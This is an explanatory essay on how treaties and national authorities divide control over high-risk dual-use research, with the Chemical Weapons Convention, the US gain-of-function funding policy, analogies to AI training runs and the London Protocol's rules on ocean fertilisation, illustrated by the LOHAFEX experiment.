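# International limits and national approval for high-risk dual-use research

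## What it means to split control between a treaty and a state

Under several treaties on dangerous technologies, governments together negotiate limits that none of them may exceed, and each government then decides which projects may go ahead within those limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works this way. Suppose a British laboratory wants to make a few grams of a nerve agent to test an antidote. The treaty permits such chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and it caps the total amount the country may hold for those purposes at one tonne. The British government decides whether to license this particular laboratory, based on its plan and staff.

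Testing an antidote against a real nerve agent is dual-use research, meaning that its results or materials can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. A chemist could not tell from the agent alone whether it was meant for medical research or a weapon, so Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* classifies toxic chemicals by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

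The list of purposes and the one-tonne cap are ground rules, meaning limits that states negotiate and that bind all States Parties. States Parties are the states that have accepted the treaty. A ground rule can be a banned purpose, a maximum quantity or a required assessment. Split governance is the arrangement in which states jointly set the ground rules, while a national authority in each State Party applies the treaty and decides case by case whether to approve projects.

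The actual treaty is more complicated than this sketch, because an antidote test could plausibly count as either medical research or protective work, and the two have different approval rules. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, protective work must take place in a facility that the state has approved. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medical research needs no approval under the treaty, but British law still requires it to have a licence. The annex requires approval of the facility, while approval of the particular person or project comes from national law.

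### Approval, notification, audit and funding conditions

Prior approval is permission a project needs before it starts. Britain applies it to the chemicals in Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled agents. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* makes it an offence to produce, possess or use one of them for a permitted purpose without a licence, so an experiment that needs a licence cannot lawfully begin while its application goes unanswered. There are a few exemptions, such as those for saxitoxin in shellfish testing and for patients' blood samples, but the UK National Authority's *CWC Schedule 1 Licensing Regime* (2025) allows none for production. In 2025 eleven organisations received licences, two of which covered production, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

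When one State Party sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, at least 30 days ahead. Britain received one such shipment in 2025 and gave notice in time. The transfer rules do not require the OPCW's consent, so a shipment can go ahead without a reply. The rules for new facilities that handle larger amounts are closer to approval. The state must declare these facilities 180 days before work begins and conclude an agreement with the OPCW before they operate. That agreement covers how inspectors will do their job, not the merits of the research.

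An audit checks work only after it has been done. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reported that OPCW inspectors made five routine visits in Britain in 2025. Three were to industrial sites, and at one of them, inspectors used sampling and analysis to help establish whether the activity matched the declaration. The other two were to facilities at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, including the country's small-scale site for Schedule 1 chemicals. The prospect of such a visit may well deter people. A visit can also expose a plant whose work has drifted from what it declared.

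A funding condition restricts research by withholding money. In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. ASPR, the federal health department's office for emergency preparedness, published the official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A ban on federal funding alone does not stop a laboratory that takes no federal money. The policy combines the ban with a requirement that everyone involved in a project review it and attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories before funding or work may proceed. This requirement is much like prior approval, except that the applicant makes part of the judgement. In *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences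 Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, also announced independent assessments for some projects.

### From the treaty to the laboratory bench

A private company cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention and has no direct obligations under it. In Article I, governments promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. Article VI gives each state the right to use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes and requires it to make sure that nobody on its territory uses them for anything else.

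Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each State Party must prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. It must back the prohibition with criminal law that also applies to its own nationals wherever they are. It must also set up a national authority and inform the OPCW of the laws it has passed. The treaty requires the authority only as a point of contact with the OPCW and other states, and each state adds the power to license. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, in the text that the University of Oregon publishes, likewise obliges each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of biological weapons on its territory.

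In Britain, the treaty's limits reach individual chemists through national law. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* bans unlicensed work and gives a minister wide discretion over licences. He may grant them "in such circumstances and on such terms as he thinks fit", and may vary or revoke them by serving a notice. The UK National Authority, a small office in the energy department, gathers information on chemical activities and passes it to the OPCW, dealing with about 350 organisations a year. Universities pass the rule on to their staff. The University of Cambridge's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page warns researchers that all possession and use of Schedule 1 chemicals requires a licence.

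Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, anyone who works without a licence for an otherwise permitted purpose faces a fine, while knowingly lying to get a licence carries up to two years in prison. The heavier penalty for lying makes sense because officials rely largely on what applicants disclose when deciding whether to grant a licence.

The ground rules also depend on national record-keeping. The one-tonne cap applies to a whole country, so no single laboratory can know whether adding a few grams to its stock would breach it. Someone has to add up the holdings of every laboratory, and the British authority uses its licences partly for this.

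### States that stay out, and states that do not legislate

In August 2025 the Convention had 193 States Parties. OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025) lists four states outside it: Israel, which had signed but not ratified, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan, which had done neither. The treaty's caps and inspections do not apply to laboratories in these countries. States Parties can respond only by restricting themselves and their nationals. They may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to a state outside the treaty, or produce or use them there. Their criminal law must also cover their nationals abroad, so a chemist from a State Party should not be able to escape the ban by making weapons in one of these countries.

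Failure to legislate is much more common. According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 States Parties had laws covering all the basic measures by the end of July 2025, including prohibitions, penalties and application to nationals abroad. Another 36 had laws covering some of them. The remaining 27 had passed no such law or had not reported one. The treaty still binds these 27 states, but a private chemist there who does what it prohibits may not be breaking any national law.

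Yet 192 of the 193 had a national authority. Naming an office is easier than passing a statute, and an office without a statute can send declarations to the OPCW but probably has no power to refuse permission. All these figures are self-reported by governments, and only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025.

It's hard to judge how much these legal gaps matter. By the end of March, only 24 States Parties had declared planned activity at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026 (OPCW, 2026), so most of the countries with missing or partial laws probably have little such work to license. But the treaty exempts small medical and research laboratories from declaration, and covert weapons workshops go undeclared. A missing criminal law would do the most damage in those places. The OPCW mostly responds by offering help. Its staff review draft laws, hold workshops and send reminders.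 Its Executive Council of 41 member states can ask a government to fix a breach by a deadline, and in grave and urgent cases it must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

### Why research is harder to control than a finished product

A regulator can test a sample of a finished product, such as a pesticide, and order a recall if the test missed something. An official who approves an experiment is judging a plan and somebody's guess about the outcome, because scientists run experiments when they do not know the result. Harm can also come during the work, through a leak or an infected technician, before there is any result to examine. An authority can then close the laboratory and destroy the stocks, but everyone who has read the method still knows it. ASPR lists preventing biosafety incidents and safeguarding knowledge from high-risk experiments as separate aims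 of the American policy. That seems right, since a laboratory with a perfect safety record can still publish a dangerous method.

The nerve agent is an easy case by this standard. Chemists have known for decades what nerve agents do, and the damage they can cause depends heavily on how much of them exists, so a cap on quantity substantially limits that damage. A modified virus may behave in ways nobody predicted, and it multiplies, so a limit in grams would offer little protection.

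Research is easier for an official to control than a product, because an experiment usually takes place in one building under a named person, whereas a product may be in a million homes by the time its danger becomes clear. This is a reason to intervene early despite the uncertainty. Officials can also revisit an approval. British licence holders must report their annual production and any change of circumstances, and the minister can change or withdraw the licence if the work turns out differently from the plan.

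Two tests help to show whether split governance can cope with a particular kind of research. *Speed of harm* is the time from the start of a dangerous activity, or from an accident in it, to irreversible damage. It must be longer than the response time, which is the time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop it. *Concealment* is hiding or misdescribing a project so that an authority or another state does not learn what it involves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

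### The basic terms for AI

Wasil and colleagues studied agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports to draw lessons for artificial intelligence, which they also regard as a dual-use technology. They concluded that an international AI agreement would probably need effective verification, meaning ways for states to check that others follow the rules.

An AI *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers during a *training run*, the computation that produces a model or changes what it can do. The models behind chatbots first train by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text, and the computer adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions.

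Engineers measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the figure for a run is the total number of operations in it. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a machine.) A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × text fragments processed

so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is a fair measure of how much computation went in. It is a much looser guide to what the model can do, and looser still to how dangerous it is.

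After the text-prediction stage, developers commonly use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make highly rated behaviour more likely. If the task is to repair software, the model may write and run code many thousands of times during training. It therefore acts on computers, inside whatever enclosure the developers have built, before anyone outside the company has seen it.

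A *high-risk AI experiment* is a training run or test that could cause serious harm before any public release, either directly or through the system it produces. If the isolated environment where a model runs has a flaw, the model's actions can reach other people's machines during training or testing. Employees can also use an unreleased model internally, including to design its successor. And anyone who steals the parameter file has the model, whether or not the company meant to publish it. A rule that applied only when a company put a model on sale would come too late to prevent any of these dangers.

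## How treaties set limits on research: purposes, lists and quantities

A treaty that limits dangerous research has to define it in terms that chemists, licensing officials and inspectors can all apply. It can forbid certain purposes, list controlled materials, or set maximum quantities. The Chemical Weapons Convention does all three, while the Biological Weapons Convention relies almost entirely on forbidding certain purposes.

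### Limits by purpose

Article I of the *Biological Weapons Convention* forbids states to hold biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that they cannot justify by disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose. It does not name specific organisms. Under this rule, a vaccine manufacturer may keep anthrax bacteria, but an army may not keep them to fill bombs.

The chemical treaty follows the same approach, which lawyers call the *general purpose criterion*. Article II, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. This includes chlorine, which waterworks need in bulk. States may use toxic chemicals for peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine, for protection against toxic chemicals, and for law enforcement. They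 may also use them for military purposes that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel. Quantity matters too, and a waterworks can justify several tonnes of chlorine much more easily than a small research group can.

A purpose rule covers things nobody has invented yet. If a chemist designs a new poison to kill somebody, it is a chemical weapon under the treaty, whether or not it appears on any list.

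Inspectors cannot directly observe what a laboratory's work is for. Suppose a defence laboratory wants to know whether its gas masks would stop a new nerve agent. Its staff have to make the agent, measure how quickly it evaporates and spray it as a fine mist, because an enemy might use it that way. A weapons programme could begin with the same steps. The condition on types and quantities helps, because a laboratory needs only grams of the agent to test filters and would struggle to justify having a tonne.

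Quantity limits are less helpful in biology because organisms multiply. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no formal inspection process. As Wasil and colleagues describe, states deal with suspected violations through consultation and cooperation. For example, a government that suspects a neighbour's vaccine research is a cover for weapons work can ask the neighbour about it.

Some treaties avoid the problem by banning an activity whatever its purpose. Gupta, Biermann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering*, give the example of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers all nuclear tests, military or peaceful. Monitors then only have to detect an explosion, not establish its purpose. A similar ban on nerve agents would end the testing of antidotes and masks against them, which most governments would presumably not accept.

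### The schedules

The general purpose criterion defines what is forbidden but gives inspectors no way to choose which sites to visit. The OPCW could not visit every plant that handles toxic chemicals, so the treaty's schedules list particular chemicals for declaration and inspection.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons or ingredients for weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses on a large scale. Any declared Schedule 1 production facility is open to inspection (UK Government, 2016). A Schedule 2 site is open only if one of its plants goes above a threshold, which is 10 kg a year for one specially marked group of chemicals and higher for the others.

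An entry in the schedules can name one chemical or a family of chemicals that share a molecular core but differ in their branches. The OPCW warns in its guide that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The treaty's schedules of chemicals omitted the Novichok agents, which are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not ask to add them because they feared that a public entry would compromise their intelligence sources and advertise a new class of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, later published the structures in a book, but the schedules still did not change.

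In March 2018, attackers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. That June, Dawn Sturgess, of nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok. She died nine days later. Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, and Russia denied it.

The attack broke the treaty even though no schedule named the agent, because Article II covers any toxic chemical used to kill. But because Novichoks were not listed, a state that made them to test its masks did not have to declare the work under the Schedule 1 rules, and inspectors had no routine reason to visit the laboratory.

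### How long the 2019 additions took

On 25 October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large Novichok families to Schedule 1. Russia responded on 30 November with a five-part proposal that included one more Novichok and *carbamates*, nerve agents of a different chemical type that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons.

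The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the first proposal on 14 January 2019. Sanders-Zakre (2019), in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, reported that the Council had never approved a change to Schedule 1 before. In February the Council declined to recommend the Russian proposal because members disagreed about whether the fifth part met the criteria for listing. A State Party can stop a recommendation from becoming final by objecting within 90 days, and Russia did so in April. The decision therefore passed to the annual conference of all States Parties. In September Russia dropped the fifth part, and in November the conference accepted everything else by consensus.

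The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, after a compulsory wait of 180 days. The process took a little over 19 months from the first proposal. Without the Russian objection, the first two families could have been added to the list in about October 2019, roughly eight months sooner.

Adding the Novichok agents took 19 months, which is fairly quick for a treaty with 193 members. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, points out that States Parties were bitterly divided over Syria's compliance at the time. But governments had already known about the agents for two decades, and they proposed adding them only after an attempted murder.

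The delay also gave states time to close laboratories they did not want to declare, since they do not have to declare a facility they dismantled before the new entries took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz note that in April 2018 Russia announced the demolition of the chemical weapons centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated.

The additions were three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Listing a single chemical leaves a gap, because a chemist could alter one branch of the molecule and produce a close relative that Schedule 1 does not cover. Costanzi and Koblentz recommended listing the chemical's whole family, along with another Novichok family and more carbamates. In August 2020, two months after the additions took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny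 with a Novichok that the new entries appear not to have covered.

Listing by family closes many of these gaps. The Indian National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) counts 84 individual chemicals under the new entries, out of 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023. Family entries are harder to use because an export official with no chemistry training can look up a name but cannot easily tell whether an unfamiliar molecule belongs to a family. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* describes a proposed searchable database that would answer this question, and adds that some related agents may still be secret or may not exist yet. The database could not include secret agents, although a broad enough family entry might cover one by accident.

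A *reverse list* bans everything it does not name, including unknown substances. Gupta and colleagues describe one in the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, which lists the few substances that ships may dump and prohibits the rest. This works because few things need to be dumped at sea. Drug companies create new compounds all the time, and some are toxic, so a reverse list for chemistry would need constant additions and would probably stop much harmless work.

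### Quantities and approved facilities

Once a chemical is listed in Schedule 1, it can no longer be used in industry or agriculture, and the national cap of one tonne on holdings applies. Part VI of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also forbids a state to acquire more than one tonne in any year through production, transfers or withdrawals from old weapons stocks. Without this yearly limit, a state could make a tonne, use it up and make another in the same year.

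Production normally takes place at a *single small-scale facility* approved by the state. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These limits are useful because an inspector can measure a vessel much more easily than find out what somebody made in it months earlier.

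The annex allows some production elsewhere:

- For protective work, the state may approve one additional facility, which can make up to 10 kg a year.
- For research, medical or pharmaceutical work, it may approve other facilities that each make more than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year.
- Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes need no approval under the treaty, and the state does not have to declare them.

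(Read literally, a medical laboratory that makes exactly 100 g fits neither of the last two rules. It would have to move to the single small-scale facility, which nobody can have intended.)

Consider three laboratories that want to make a nerve agent for medical research:

| Planned output per year | Approval under the treaty | Declaration to the OPCW | Routine OPCW inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
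| 50 g | None, though national law may require a licence | None | None |
| 2 kg | The state approves the facility | The state declares the facility and its yearly activity | Yes |
| 15 kg | Production must move to the single small-scale facility, which the state approves | The state declares that facility and its yearly activity | Yes |

The laboratory working with 50 g of the agent must still keep to a permitted purpose, and its stock counts towards the one-tonne national limit. If it sends any of the agent abroad, the rules on transfers also apply.

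Each year, the state must report what staff at the 2 kg laboratory made, used and stored. At least 90 days before the next year begins, it must also report what they plan to make that year. Inspectors check that the laboratory makes only the declared chemicals, that the amounts are consistent with the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted any. The frequency of inspections depends on the risk from the chemicals and the work.

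The 15 kg project is too large for an ordinary approved facility. Its managers could move production to the single small-scale facility, reduce it to 10 kg, or split it between two approved sites making 7.5 kg each. They could split it because the annex limits the output of each medical facility but not the number of facilities. The OPCW would still receive declarations from both sites.

Each state decides what its approval involves. Australia's chemical weapons act uses permits with conditions (Australian Government, 1994). Officials can vary or revoke the permits, and national inspectors check compliance.

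### Where the numbers fail

Laboratories that each stay below 100 g a year can together produce a large amount without declaring it. A hundred medical laboratories making 99 g each produce 9.9 kg a year in total, and none of them has to appear in a declaration. A single laboratory with the same output would need approval and would be inspected. The national one-tonne limit still applies, but it would take more than 10,000 such laboratories to reach it.

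A government that licenses every laboratory, as Britain does, can add up the amounts and spot an unusual total. If a government has no licensing law, the OPCW has no routine way to do this for it, although another state could request a challenge inspection. Hiding a stockpile across a hundred laboratories would be impractical, because each one adds people who might talk. The exemption also spares small medical laboratories a lot of paperwork, and it is probably a reasonable compromise if the main concern is a military arsenal.

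The quantity thresholds look less adequate when the concern is the murder of individuals. A medical laboratory may make more Novichok in a year without declaring it than would fit in a small perfume bottle. Kelle asks whether OPCW members would be willing to develop new tools to deal with chemical attacks on individuals. A state planning an assassination is unlikely to declare the batch, so lower thresholds alone would not do much.

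The 100 g threshold also applies to every Schedule 1 chemical, regardless of potency. If chemists discovered an agent ten times as toxic as the existing ones, 100 g of it could do far more damage, but the rule would still appear just as sensible. Limits on the computation used in an AI training run can become outdated in the same way when training methods improve.

The treaty is stricter about protective work. A defence laboratory that makes 50 g of nerve agent to test masks gets no exemption and must work at the single small-scale facility or the one additional protective site. If it uses the additional site, the state must identify the site to the OPCW as protective and report the production methods as well as the quantities. Defensive research is hard to distinguish from the early stages of a weapons programme, and these rules partly compensate by letting inspectors know where the work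 is and how much agent it involves. A state could still evade the stricter rules by describing a protective project as medical, which would be easy for work on an antidote.

### How each kind of rule changes

A ban by purpose needs no amendment when someone invents a new agent. States may still disagree about what the ban covers, but if they can agree on an interpretation, they can record it without changing the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has only 15 articles, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page notes that States Parties have supplemented them over the years.

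States Parties can change the schedules through the simplified procedure they used for the Novichoks. Even without an objection, a change takes effect about nine months after the Council's recommendation, because the procedure includes a 90-day period and a 180-day period. The existing rules then apply to the new chemicals automatically, with little further delay. The OPCW (2020) confirmed this in guidance that referred states to the declaration duties already in Part VI.

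States can use the same procedure to change numbers in the Verification Annex, provided the change is only administrative or technical. One such change concerns saxitoxin, a shellfish poison in Schedule 1 that laboratories use for medical diagnosis. A state sending up to 5 milligrams of it abroad for that purpose can now notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer instead of 30 days before. Raising the national limit above one tonne would be much harder to justify as a technical change.

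### AI and chemical research

In 2025 a working group of 15 experts studied AI for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March with 16 recommendations to the organisation. They do not bind States Parties.

The group found that AI already helps chemists propose new molecules, predict how toxic they will be and plan how to make them. It cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical weapons. Turning a predicted poison into a usable one would still take considerable work, since someone has to make it and test the prediction. But software like this could reduce the time and expertise needed for the early stages.

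The general purpose criterion already covers a weapon that a chemist designs with AI. The schedules are more likely to miss it, because states can list a chemical only after somebody has identified it. The working group noted that future threats may fall outside the existing schedules, and suggested using AI to look for chemicals that might belong in future amendments. It also recommended that OPCW staff explore tools that could find new routes to known chemical weapons, particularly routes that use unscheduled ingredients. This research would be defensive, but it would look alarming outside the OPCW because routes that help inspectors would also help a poisoner who obtained the results.

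Automation could also make it harder to tell who is doing what. A *cloud laboratory* carries out experiments that customers order online, and a *self-driving laboratory* uses AI to choose the next experiment from the results of the last. Using these, a person could in principle design and make a complex molecule without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity, and the person whose purpose matters might be in a different country from the laboratory. The OPCW group suggested that providers could check customers' identities and screen requests for prohibited chemicals. It also recommended a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual queries on synthesis platforms. The group noted that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings.

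Some of the recommendations would make it easier to check compliance with the existing rules. OPCW staff could use AI to turn old and new declarations into searchable data and flag inconsistencies, with experts reviewing the results. This might reveal a facility whose reported production does not match its reported stocks. It would miss laboratories that make less than 100 g, because states do not have to declare them.

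Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, points out that the OPCW cannot make an AI company share its safety tests or consult the organisation before releasing a model. National law would have to impose such a duty.

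## How a state approves one experiment: ocean fertilisation and Antarctica

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves each state to design its own licensing procedure. A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, the treaty on dumping at sea, sets out much of the procedure for approving an ocean fertilisation experiment. It specifies what officials must examine before issuing a permit, what conditions the permit must contain and what the government must publish, but the state still makes the final decision. The amendment has not entered into force, but it is probably the fullest treaty text on how a government should approve a single experiment.

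Large parts of the ocean contain plenty of nitrate and phosphate but little iron, which limits the growth of plankton. In *ocean fertilisation* experiments, a ship adds iron so that algae multiply and take up carbon dioxide. Some of that carbon could stay out of the atmosphere for a long time if the dead algae sink deep enough. Decaying algae can also use up the oxygen in deep water, and some blooms are toxic. Dotto and Pelkey (2015), in *Assessing Scientific Legitimacy*, trace the rules back to 2007, when several companies planned to put large quantities of iron into the sea and the bad publicity pushed governments to act.

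### A ban with one exception

The text of the amendment is in *Resolution LP.4(8) on the Amendment to the London Protocol* (2013), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty's meetings. A new Article 6bis forbids states to let anyone place matter in the sea for the kinds of marine geoengineering listed in Annex 4, unless that annex provides for a permit. Annex 5 describes the assessment a project must pass to get one.

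The amendment defines *marine geoengineering* as a deliberate intervention to manipulate natural processes in the sea that could have harmful effects, especially widespread, long-lasting or severe ones. So far Annex 4 lists only ocean fertilisation, which is any activity intended mainly to make plankton grow. This does not include fish farms or artificial reefs. Adding iron to feed salmon, one stated aim of a 2012 release off Haida Gwaii in Canada, would count because the salmon benefit only if the plankton grow. A state may consider a permit for ocean fertilisation only if the project is legitimate scientific research, and the ban covers all other ocean fertilisation, however small the project.

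Unlike the Protocol's reverse list for ordinary waste, Annex 4 restricts only the techniques it names. The wording of Article 6bis does not fit the description of Annex 4 in IMO's public overview, *Marine geoengineering*, as a "positive list" of methods proven safe. If a company spread alkaline rock powder from a ship so that seawater absorbed more carbon dioxide, the new ban would not apply, because that technique is not on the list, although the older rules on dumping might. Article 6bis also covers only matter placed from vessels, aircraft, platforms and other structures at sea, so releasing the same powder through a pipe from the shore would probably fall outside it even if the technique were listed.

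### An application from start to finish

Annex 5 contains the general requirements. IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* provides the detail for ocean fertilisation, and the parties confirmed it in 2013 as the framework to use. In October 2026 they again adopted a framework for ocean fertilisation, with the same broad stages.

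Suppose a university wants to spread iron over 100 square kilometres of open ocean. It may not be obvious which government should decide whether to allow it, because the ship could fly one country's flag, load the iron in another's port and carry scientists paid by a third. Under the 2010 framework, these states should agree on which of them will lead. If the experiment takes place in the waters of one of them, that state should lead.

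Officials first check that the project is ocean fertilisation and that it has "proper scientific attributes". There are four criteria:

- The experiment should answer a question that adds to scientific knowledge, and the team should explain why no other method would answer it.
- Economic interests should not influence the design, conduct or outcome, and nobody should profit directly from the experiment. Fees for services and later income from patents are acceptable.
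- Other scientists should review the proposal.
- The team should commit itself to publishing the results in a peer-reviewed journal and releasing the data by a stated time.

A project that fails any of these cannot continue without revision. The rule on profit is the most contentious now, because companies want to finance trials by selling carbon credits. A strict official would reject such a trial, while a lenient one might treat the credits as a future financial benefit that did not influence the science. In 2025 the parties were still trying to agree on what the rule means, according to the IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*.

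The environmental assessment comes next and takes up most of the framework. The team describes the site, the amount and source of the iron, and where currents are likely to carry it. It also writes an *impact hypothesis*, a short statement of the expected consequences. The assessment should cover oxygen loss, acidification, harmful blooms, the release of other greenhouse gases, and "nutrient robbing", in which a bloom consumes nutrients that plankton downstream would otherwise have used.

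For each part of the ecosystem that the state wants to protect, assessors estimate how likely an effect is and how serious it would be. They can combine the two in a matrix, where a severe effect with a high probability is a high risk and a negligible effect is a very low risk whatever its probability. The framework describes such estimates as "at best, semi-quantitative".

IMO's *Assessment Framework* has no threshold below which experiments are exempt, unlike the chemical treaty, which has a 100-gram exemption for medical laboratories. Even a small experiment therefore needs an assessment, though a less detailed one. The framework also sets no maximum amount of iron, so an official who thinks a project is too large has to argue from its predicted effects.

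Before deciding, the state should consult everyone with a stake in the project. It should notify any country the experiment might affect and seek the consent of those with jurisdiction in the area of potential impact. The framework allows the state to go ahead even if one of them refuses, although the general law of the sea still protects a country's rights in its own waters. The treaty's secretariat learns of the project after the initial test but has no vote.

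The state should then approve the project only if the team has satisfactorily completed every earlier step and conditions are in place to minimise disturbance. If the risks or uncertainties are unacceptable, it should reject the project or ask for changes. An approval applies to a defined area and period. The public should be able to read the assessment when the state announces its decision.

During the experiment, the team monitors whether it is meeting the conditions and whether the sea is responding as the impact hypothesis predicted. If the hypothesis proves wrong, the state can change or revoke its authorisation. This power is most useful when the team adds iron several times, because nobody can remove iron that has already dissolved.

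### What binds the state

The 2010 framework is a set of recommendations, with almost every step phrased as "should". Annex 5 will make some of these steps mandatory for states that accept the amendment, once it is in force.

| Step | Duty under the amendment | Left to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Initial test | Consider a permit only for legitimate scientific research | Whether this project is legitimate |
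| Environmental assessment | Specify the effects on health and marine life; drop the project if there is too little information to predict them | How much information is enough |
| Consultation | Consult stakeholders before the final decision | Whether to notify affected countries, seek their consent and consider outside expert advice, all of which it "should" do |
| Permit | Find that the project prevents pollution or minimises it "as far as practicable"; set conditions on material, site, method and monitoring | What is practicable |
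| Afterwards | Publish the assessment and the permit, and report them to the secretariat | How often to review the permit |

Annex 5 is unclear in one place about whether consultation is a duty or a recommendation. Under paragraph 26, a state may issue a permit only if it has fulfilled "the consultation requirements" in three earlier paragraphs, but those paragraphs contain the recommendations to notify neighbours and seek their consent. A government that never told its neighbours could claim that it had no requirement to fulfil, and the neighbours could claim that its permit was invalid. The neighbours' reading seems better because it gives the word "requirements" some meaning, but even then the state would only have to ask for consent, not obtain it.

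According to IMO, governments can also seek advice on proposals from a roster of outside specialists, which the parties began work on in 2014. This advice does not bind the state either.

### LOHAFEX

In 2009, before the assessment framework existed, Germany had to decide whether to allow an experiment called LOHAFEX. It was a joint project of the Alfred Wegener Institute, Germany's polar research centre, and India's National Institute of Oceanography. The institutes planned to spread 20 tonnes of iron sulphate over 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean to study how iron affects plankton and the carbon cycle.

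Two sets of international guidance already applied. In May 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had agreed a moratorium on ocean fertilisation, except for small-scale studies in coastal waters. That October the parties to the London treaties had adopted a resolution that allowed only legitimate scientific research and called for the utmost caution in assessing it.

The German government's later answers to parliamentary questions about the project are in Deutscher Bundestag's *Das LOHAFEX-Experiment im südlichen Polarmeer* (2009). Planning began in 2005, but the environment ministry heard about the experiment only in November 2008, through an enquiry from the Foreign Office. On 7 January 2009 the research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town with 48 scientists. Six days later, while the ship was on its way to the site, the research ministry suspended the experiment after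 widespread criticism. It told the institute to commission an independent assessment of the environmental risks, as Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended* (2009) reported.

A British and a German marine research institute reviewed the ecology, and two German law institutes reviewed the legal position. A French institute declined because it had limited capacity and no experience of large iron experiments. The ecologists expected no serious or lasting damage. The Alfred Wegener Institute welcomed the result in a statement, *Polarstern expedition “LOHAFEX” can be conducted*, in which its director said the experts had fully confirmed the institute's own risk assessment.

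The Federal Environment Ministry (2009) disagreed, objecting in a press release that the site was not in coastal waters, that nobody had guaranteed independent monitoring and that the risk assessment had gaps. The site was surely not coastal in the ordinary sense, since it was in the middle of the South Atlantic, in water 3,800 metres deep. But the moratorium did not define coastal waters, and lawyers disagreed about whether it was binding. The nature conservation agency, which had found the gaps in the risk assessment, thought harmful effects were possible but would probably be short-lived.

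On 26 January the research ministry let the experiment go ahead. It relied on the outside reviews, but the government also gave parliament reasons unrelated to the experiment's safety. Chancellor Angela Merkel and India's prime minister had been present when the institutes agreed on the project in 2007, and Indian officials had pressed Germany to keep its commitments. Cancelling could have damaged Germany's reputation as a reliable research partner.

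The team began adding iron the next day. Martin, Rutgers van der Loeff and colleagues (2013), in *Iron fertilization enhanced net community production but not downward particle flux*, report a first dose of 2 tonnes of iron, in 10 tonnes of iron sulphate. Spread over 300 square kilometres, that is about 7 milligrams of iron per square metre. After 18 days the team added another 2 tonnes of iron, which brought the total to about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate, the amount in the original plan.

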